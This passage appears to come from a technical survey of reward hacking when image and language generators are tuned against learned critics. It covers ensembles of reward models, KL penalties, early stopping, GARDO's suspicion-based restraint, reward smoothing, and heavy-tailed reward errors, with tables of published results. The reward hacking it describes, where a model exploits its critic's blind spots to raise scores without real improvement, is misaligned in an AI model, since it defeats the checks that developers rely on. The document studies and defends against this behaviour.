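| Evolved images added as non-faces | Faces found | False alarms | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,045 | 1,018 | 69.2% |
| All that fooled the original detector | 1,062 | 615 | 76.4% |
| Only those that FDLib rejected | 1,022 | 488 | 75.7% |
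| Those a person picked | 1,043 | 543 | 74.7% |

The check reduced false alarms further but didn't serve its purpose, since the detector retrained with it found 40 fewer faces than the one retrained without it. Each row covers only one detector, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

FDLib also found only 821 of the 1,213 faces, so an evolved image it rejected might still have resembled a face. And if an abstract pattern fooled both detectors, the check would leave it out of the retraining data, so the retrained detector wouldn't learn to reject it. Patterns can fool more than one detector, since some of the group's evolved non-faces also passed commercial face detectors.

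### Five reward models with the same bad habits

Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much variety a group of critics needs. They trained five language models from scratch, identical except for their random seeds, then made five reward models from each, again using different seeds. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. Their scores differed much more on answers from a language model tuned on one of them, especially between reward models built from different original models.

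In one test, either a single reward model or a group of five picked the best of several summaries. A larger reward model then compared the chosen summary with one from the untuned language model.

| Selector | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| One reward model, on average | 85.3% |
| Mean of five from the same original model | 87.3% |
| Mean of five from different original models | 90% |

Choosing between the mean, the median and a penalty for disagreement mattered less than how varied the models were. The mean usually did about as well as any other rule, and the minimum was generally worse.

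Even the more varied groups had shared weaknesses. After a chatbot was tuned on one of them, about half of its answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training comparisons. Summaries doubled in length when rewarded for quality, and became shorter and less specific when rewarded for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models all extrapolated in the same way once the answers no longer resembled the training data, an error that disagreement between critics can't reveal.

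### Two rewards for one generator

Hong and colleagues found a similar mix of improvement and shared failure in images. When they tuned Janus-Pro on HPS and Grounding DINO together, the scores rose more moderately and steadily than with either reward alone. The table gives GPT-4o's ratings for the larger generator. T2I-R1 is an existing training method that combines HPS, Grounding DINO, ORM and a model that answers questions about images.

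| Rewards | Realism | Consistency with prompt | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.547 | 0.434 | 0.553 | 0.469 |
| HPS | 0.475 | 0.416 | 0.653 | 0.451 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.517 | 0.445 | 0.544 | 0.469 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.570 | 0.478 | 0.676 | 0.516 |
| T2I-R1's four rewards | 0.593 | 0.466 | 0.673 | 0.516 |
| HPS, Grounding DINO and ArtifactReward | 0.647 | 0.478 | 0.588 | 0.523 |

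Tuning with either reward alone made the pictures less realistic, but tuning with both made them more realistic than before. The combination prevented reward hacking, according to GPT-4o's ratings. Using four rewards instead of two made no difference to the overall score.

Hong and colleagues still found oversaturated colours in the images, which they attribute to training that favoured gains in HPS. The images also still had duplicated limbs and distorted objects. Changing the rule for combining the critics wouldn't fix these flaws, because neither critic reliably detects them. Adding ArtifactReward improved realism further because it detects flaws the other two miss.

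### When a weak critic makes things worse

Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo with four critics. CLIP and ICT mainly measure how well a picture matches its prompt, and HPS and HP measure human preference. Tuning on CLIP alone for 400 steps raised both prompt-matching scores, CLIP by 7.3% and ICT by 6.2%, but lowered both preference scores, HPS by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%.

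Ba and colleagues argue that a single target score for all prompts encourages reward hacking, because some prompts can't produce pictures that score as high as others. Their method sets separate targets:

1. Generate 50 pictures for each prompt before tuning, score them with all four critics and keep the undominated ones as targets.
2. Tune the generator so that the scores of its weaker pictures move towards those targets. The program matches pictures to targets in a way that keeps the total distance small.
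3. Have GPT-4o look for early signs of damage. If it finds any, drop the critic responsible and return to an earlier version of the generator.
4. Continue with the remaining critics, using better pictures from the current batch as new targets.

GPT-4o's judgments matched those of human experts on 90.5% of 200 test images. Tuning with GPT-4o left only two critics, ICT and HP. These were also the best at predicting human choices, with accuracies of 87.6% and 88.5%, compared with 72.9% for HPS and 60.3% for CLIP. Some of the same researchers had built both ICT and one of the two datasets in this test.

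The next table compares the tuned generators with the original. The last column shows how often ten evaluators preferred the Pareto method's picture to that row's.

| Tuned on | Better on ICT and HP | Better on all four critics | Worse on all four | People preferred the Pareto method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP alone | 36.2% | 13.7% | 4.1% | 61.3% |
| HPS alone | 20.8% | 8.0% | 3.1% | 74.2% |
| Weighted sum of all four | 28.3% | 13.4% | 2.6% | 79.6% |
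| Pareto method | 48.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% | – |

The weighted sum raised all four critics' scores on no more pictures than HP alone did. People preferred the Pareto method's pictures to the untuned generator's 76.3% of the time. They preferred them to the weighted sum's slightly more often, so the weighted sum may not have improved the pictures at all. The Pareto method's lead was smallest over HP alone, which suggests that much of its success came from having one good critic.

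Dropping weak critics also helped. When Ba and colleagues used only the fixed targets from the first step, 7.4% of pictures improved according to all four critics. The figure would be 6.25% if each critic chose between the two pictures at random and independently. Letting GPT-4o remove critics raised the share from 7.4% to 14.9%, even though the removed critics still counted in the measure.

*POCA* (2026) uses Pareto sorting differently, to train generators to draw text that is both accurate and attractive. In each group of pictures for a prompt, only the undominated and fully dominated ones affect the update. This avoids choosing weights for the critics, but a picture that gets the highest score from one critic by fooling it will still be undominated.

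A weak critic can also interfere with a search that picks pictures without changing the generator. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) searched for starting noise that led to high-scoring pictures. They found that the search could overfit to one critic's biases and reported that a group of critics worked well across different benchmarks. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) found less benefit from a group with another type of generator. Selecting with a group of critics beat ImageReward alone on spatial relations, at 0.29 to 0.27, and tied on counting. It did worse on colour, shape, texture and complex prompts, with the largest gaps, of 0.04, on shape and texture.

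### Using disagreement as a warning

He and colleagues tune on one reward and use two others, the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, only to flag suspicious pictures. For each picture, they calculate

suspicion = share of the batch it beats on the main reward − average share it beats on the other two

A storefront picture that ranks above 95% of the batch on text recognition, but only 20% on aesthetics and 30% on ImageReward, gets 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, where 0.25 is the average of the two lower ranks. Because the calculation uses ranks within the batch, the three critics don't need comparable scales. Training then restrains the generator only on the most suspicious pictures, about 10% of them.

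For comparison, they also tuned a generator on a weighted sum, with 80% of the weight on text recognition and 10% on each of the others. Its text score rose much more slowly. The comparison shows how fast the generator learned to write, but not which method produced better pictures.

A warning based on disagreement depends on the other critics detecting the problem, and both of these often missed the damage in Hong and colleagues' pairs. A storefront with perfect lettering and a warped door could score well on all three critics and trigger no warning.

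## Limiting how far the search can go

The defences so far give the search a better critic. Developers can also leave the critic unchanged and restrict the search, by narrowing the range of pictures it can make, penalising it for moving away from a decent starting point, or stopping it early. The critic still has all its errors, but the search may not reach the worst of them.

### Searching only among realistic pictures

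Suppose a program can draw only faces, which it assembles from a library of eyes, noses and mouths. With a face detector as the critic, evolution couldn't produce an abstract pattern that scores well, but it could still favor the parts with the strongest contrasts, even if they look odd together.

A trained generator can restrict the search in a similar way. Freiberger and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers used evolution to search the codes of a fingerprint generator and found synthetic fingerprints that each matched many real ones. The restriction kept the images looking like fingerprints, but the matching software still accepted the wrong fingerprints.

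Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, did this with photographs. Their generator, *G*, turns a code *y* into a picture, and gradient ascent changes only the code. It looks for the code that maximises

*f*(*G*(*y*)) − 0.005 × |*y*|

where *f* is the classifier's internal score for a class and |*y*| is the length of the code. They also kept each number in the code within the range that real photographs typically produce, which made the pictures much better.

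The results included lifelike candles, table lamps and birds, even though the classifier was CaffeNet, a close relative of the easily fooled AlexNet. But Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between a picture's score and how recognisable it was. They chose the search settings by looking at the pictures, so a person still did some of the selecting.

They also tested how much of the realism came from the generator. They trained three new classifiers, each on 1,000 classes of ordinary photographs and 1,000 classes of altered ones. The altered photographs had their quarters shuffled, their colour channels swapped or their details blurred. For the altered classes, the same generator produced cut-up objects, wrong colours and blurry pictures. A generator trained on realistic photographs can therefore draw something unrealistic if the critic rewards it.

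Other flaws in a critic produce more natural-looking images. The picture for "lawn mower" included grass, which suggests that the classifier had learned to rely on the lawn. If a critic overrates both static and grass, and the generator can't easily draw static, the search can still raise its score by adding grass. The image looks better, but the critic is still rewarding the wrong thing.

It also matters how the limit measures distance, because a small change to an image's pixels can greatly change the critic's description of it. Freiberger and colleagues ran gradient searches that started from an existing picture and let each colour value change by up to 15 levels out of 255. The result fooled CLIP about as well as an image made from noise, while limits of 10 or less gave poor results. At 15 levels, the altered picture still looked much like the original to a person, but CLIP's descriptions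 of the two had a similarity of only 0.29.

### Charging for distance

In reward tuning, the usual starting point is the original generator, which already makes decent pictures. The KL penalty charges the tuned generator for making pictures with different probabilities. Training then maximises

average score − *β* × KL

where *β* sets the strength of the penalty and

KL = Σ *P*(*x*) log [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)]

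*P*(*x*) is the tuned generator's probability of making picture *x*, and *Q*(*x*) is the original's. If the two generators are identical, the ratio *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*) is 1 for every picture and the penalty is zero. The best possible *P*(*x*) is proportional to *Q*(*x*) × *e*^(score / *β*), a standard result that He and colleagues use.

Suppose 99% of a generator's storefront images look normal and score 0.5 for their lettering, while the other 1% have perfect lettering on a warped building and score 1. The table shows the ideal result of tuning the generator at different penalty strengths.

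| *β* | Warped storefronts | Average score | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 1% | 0.505 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.508 | 0.002 |
| 0.25 | 7% | 0.535 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 | 60% | 0.80 | 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 99.6% | 0.998 | 4.6 |

Tuning hardly changes anything when the penalty is strong, but the exploit takes over when it is weak, and most of the change happens within a fairly narrow range of *β*. The penalty depends on how much the probabilities change, not on whether the change is an improvement, so the table would be the same if the rare storefronts were the best pictures the generator could make.

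Developers can't add up the probabilities of all possible pictures, so they usually calculate the penalty one denoising step at a time. In Liu and colleagues' method, both generators predict the next picture and add the same amount of random noise, which reduces the formula to

KL = (distance between the predictions)² / (2 × variance of the noise)

If the predictions differ by 0.2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the KL is 0.04 / 0.02 = 2. Doubling the difference raises it to 8. *RewardFlow* (2026) uses a related penalty when changing a single picture, which pulls the changed picture's code back towards the original's.

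### How much the penalty helps

Liu and colleagues' PickScore results suggest that the penalty can reduce the gain in score only slightly. According to figures collected in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), tuning raised the score from 22.34 to 23.41 without the penalty and to 23.31 with it, about a tenth less gain. Liu and colleagues report that the penalty prevented the loss of variety.

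*dFlowGRPO* (2026) reached 0.93 on GenEval, the object-based reward, after 3,300 steps both with and without the penalty. The penalised generator did better on most other reward models. In *Flow-DPPO* (2026), which tuned a generator on several rewards at once, a small penalty reduced early reward hacking and slightly improved the final result on the main reward.

These experiments use reward models to judge other reward models. *Fine-Tuning of Continuous-Time Diffusion Models as Entropy-Regularized Control* (2024) includes a cleaner test, though not on images. It uses TFBind, a biological task where the true reward is known. Without a penalty, the proxy reached 1.0 and the true reward was 0.76. With the paper's version of the penalty, the proxy was about 1% lower, at 0.989, but the true reward was much higher, at 0.88.

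The right penalty strength is hard to know in advance. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* found that one generator, SDXL, made high-quality pictures with a penalty weight of 10, while the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.4 broke down at that weight and did best at 0.1. Testing each weight took a separate 32-hour run on a high-end graphics processor. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) found that a stronger penalty preserved more variety but reduced the gains in prompt matching and human preference scores.

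### Stopping early

Another way to limit the search is to stop it before the pictures get worse. This is less useful for evolution that starts from static, because there may never be a good picture to stop at. A pretrained generator starts with good pictures, so an early version may have improved without yet learning the exploits.

It is hard to know when to stop, because the reward keeps rising during reward hacking. *ReDiF* (2025), which trains a fast generator to match a slower one, found that its reward stayed high or kept rising after the pictures had stopped improving. Further training produced visible artefacts that the reward didn't penalise. *ReDiF* therefore fixed the length of training using a separate measure of how closely generated pictures resemble real ones.

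*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that DDPO and AlignProp, a gradient-based method, relied on people inspecting the pictures to decide when to stop training, which is hard to do at scale. Wang and colleagues add that early stopping can end training before the generator has learned everything useful.

Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty does more than early stopping. In experiments with language models, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that at any given distance from the original model, the penalty did not change the true score, which came from a second reward model. The penalty only made training settle sooner, though the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings. For images, Liu and colleagues found that the penalty was not equivalent to early stopping, because a penalised generator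 could eventually match the reward of an unpenalised one without losing image quality.

Clark and colleagues compared both with a third option, scaling down the changes after training. Their tuning leaves the original weights alone and learns a separate set of adjustments, known as LoRA weights. After training, they multiply every adjustment by a number below 1. If tuning added 0.4 to a weight, a multiplier of 0.5 reduces that to 0.2.

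One study tuned on HPS, used PickScore as a rough check for overfitting, and found that scaling back the adjustments worked better than early stopping or the KL penalty. Scaling is also convenient because a developer can try many multipliers after a single run. But HPS and PickScore are closely related reward models, so the check could miss errors they share.

*PAST* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shortens the denoising process during training. It stops denoising a picture once it looks clean and the parts of it linked to related words in the prompt line up. This saves computing time and avoids training on late steps that add little. *PAST* also strengthens the KL penalty as the noise disappears, so the generator has more freedom early on, when the broad layout forms.

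### Restraining only suspicious pictures

An ordinary KL penalty applies to every picture, including those whose high scores are deserved. GARDO, the method by He and colleagues, tries to avoid this. It builds on Flow-GRPO and repeats these steps:

1. Generate 24 pictures for each prompt and calculate how far each one's score is above or below the group's average. Unlike Flow-GRPO, don't divide by the standard deviation.
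2. Multiply each positive advantage by the picture's distance from the most similar picture in the group. Leave negative ones alone.
3. Apply the KL penalty only to the most suspicious pictures, which the main reward ranks much higher than two extra reward models do. Start with the top 10%, then raise or lower that share by a tenth when average suspicion goes above or below its range over the last 20 rounds.
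4. Update the generator.
5. Replace the reference model with a copy of the current generator when the KL passes 0.0001, or after 100 steps at most.

If two pictures both have an advantage of 1, and their distances are 0.1 and 0.3, step 2 reduces their advantages to 0.1 and 0.3. Training then favours the more unusual picture.

He and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two tasks, each with its own reward. The table also gives scores on HPSv3, a newer version of HPS that no run trained on, and a measure of how much pictures for the same prompt vary.

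| Task and method | Steps | Score on the task | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning, text | – | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| Flow-GRPO, no penalty | 600 | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.2 |
| Penalty on every picture | 600 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 |
| GARDO, longer run | 1,400 | 0.96 | 9.51 | 21.0 |
| Before tuning, GenEval | – | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| Flow-GRPO, no penalty | 2,000 | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
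| Penalty on every picture | 2,000 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 2,000 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

On the text task, Flow-GRPO produced much better lettering but worse pictures, including the noisy storefronts described earlier. GARDO got nearly the same text score in the same number of steps, while its HPSv3 score and variety stayed close to where they started. The longer run produced even better lettering, but its HPSv3 score fell below that of the untuned generator.

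The ordinary penalty kept HPSv3 higher than GARDO did on both tasks. GARDO learned the task faster, but its HPSv3 fell from 9.70 to 9.27 on GenEval. The comparison isn't exact, because the ordinary penalty had a weight of 0.01 and GARDO's was 0.04. The measures also come from programs rather than people.

Liu and colleagues found that more training let the ordinary penalty catch up, so it might do so here too. When He and colleagues extended training from 400 to 1,200 steps with another tuning method, DiffusionNFT, the penalised generator's GenEval score rose from 0.72 to 0.90, but its HPSv3 score fell from 11.51 to 10.04. GARDO reached 0.95 and 12.17 in 400 steps. Even with GARDO's diversity step, variety fell from 21.8 to 14.6.

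GARDO's changing reference model also weakens the limit. The reference changes at least 20 times over 2,000 steps. Each change removes the penalty for the distance the generator has already moved from the original, which lets it move further away. The method then depends on its two extra reward models to detect when the pictures are getting worse.

### When the original generator is the problem

He and colleagues replace the reference because the original generator has its own faults. If it can't do something people want, a penalty for differing from it discourages the trained generator from learning to do it. They tested this by training the generator to draw one to nine objects and then asking for 10 or 11. The table shows how often it drew the right number.

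| Method | 1–9 objects | 10 objects | 11 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 28% | 1% | 1% |
| Penalty with *β* = 0.04 | 41% | 9% | 7% |
| Penalty with *β* = 0.01 | 56% | 27% | 15% |
| No penalty | 77% | 28% | 15% |
| GARDO | 77% | 38% | 18% |

The stronger penalty blocked much of the real improvement in counting. The weaker penalty lowered accuracy on the trained numbers but barely changed it on 10 and 11. These runs all lasted 2,000 steps, so they show that the penalty slows learning, but a penalised generator might still learn to count with more training.

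### Following a smoother reward

Kim and Sim's method, reward sharpness-aware fine-tuning, limits which score gains the generator can follow, without penalising it for how far it moves. It replaces each picture's own score with the lowest score within a small distance of that picture. Suppose one picture scores 0.9 but drops to 0.3 after a tiny change, while another scores 0.7 and drops only to 0.65. Ordinary tuning favours the first picture, but this method favours the second.

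Checking every nearby picture would take too long, so the program uses the gradient to estimate the worst small change:

*x*′ = *x* − *ρ* × ∇*r*(*x*) / |∇*r*(*x*)|

Here *r* is the reward model, ∇*r* is its gradient and *ρ* is the size of the change. The program makes this change to the picture and a similar one to the generator's weights, calculates the gradient at the changed picture and weights, and uses it to update the original weights. The reward model needs no retraining.

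Kim and Sim tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS using four existing gradient methods, with and without their own method added. The table shows the results on HPS's own test prompts.

| Tuning method | HPS, alone | HPS, smoothed | PickScore, alone | PickScore, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT | 26.87 | 28.28 | 20.67 | 20.91 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 32.02 | 20.21 | 21.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 35.81 | 21.96 | 22.13 |
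| DRTune | 34.93 | 35.57 | 21.91 | 21.92 |

Before tuning, the scores were 23.57 on HPS and 20.55 on PickScore. AlignProp alone raised HPS but lowered PickScore, a typical sign of reward hacking. The smoothed version raised both. The other gains were smaller, and DRTune's PickScore hardly changed.

The smoothed runs also scored higher on HPS, the reward they were trained on. They may simply have been better at optimising it, since Kim and Sim didn't adjust the existing methods' settings to improve their results. Smoothing also didn't consistently keep the generator near its starting point. It lowered a standard measure of the difference between the tuned and original generators' pictures from 76 to 49 with ReFL, but raised it from 89 to 93 with DRTune.

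The researchers also asked 17 people to compare the pictures, but they say the study was too small for firm conclusions. Smoothing can remove a narrow spike in the score, but a critic that generally scores oversaturated colours higher will still do so after a tiny change to the picture.

### Rare errors that outweigh the penalty

Kwa and colleagues argue mathematically that the KL penalty can fail when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A generator can then reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the original generator, by very occasionally producing a hugely overrated picture.

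Suppose, as in the earlier heavy-tailed example, that one in 100 of the original generator's pictures has an error above 10, one in 10,000 has an error above 100, and so on. The table shows three ways to raise the average score by at least about 10.

| Size of the error | Original frequency | New frequency | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.08 |
| Over 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
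| Over 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00015 |

The more extreme the error, the less the generator has to change. In the last row, 99,999 pictures out of 100,000 are no better than before, yet the average score has risen by at least about 10 and the penalty is almost zero. A small limit on the KL wouldn't prevent this.

The theorem shows that such a generator exists, but it doesn't show that training would find it. Kwa and colleagues also searched for text that a language reward model would greatly overrate, and their best example fell far short of the generator in the theorem. Using it 1% of the time would have produced a KL of about 13 while raising the average reward by less than 0.03.

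Many image critics have a maximum score, which also rules out this failure. Developers could cap rewards that have no maximum, although Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can cause new problems if very large rewards are sometimes deserved.

Even when the critic's errors aren't heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues can guarantee good results from a weak KL penalty only if those errors are independent of quality, which they doubt is true in practice. In the storefront example, no picture scores above 1, but the critic gives that score only to the warped buildings. Weakening the penalty to 0.05 makes almost every picture a warped building.
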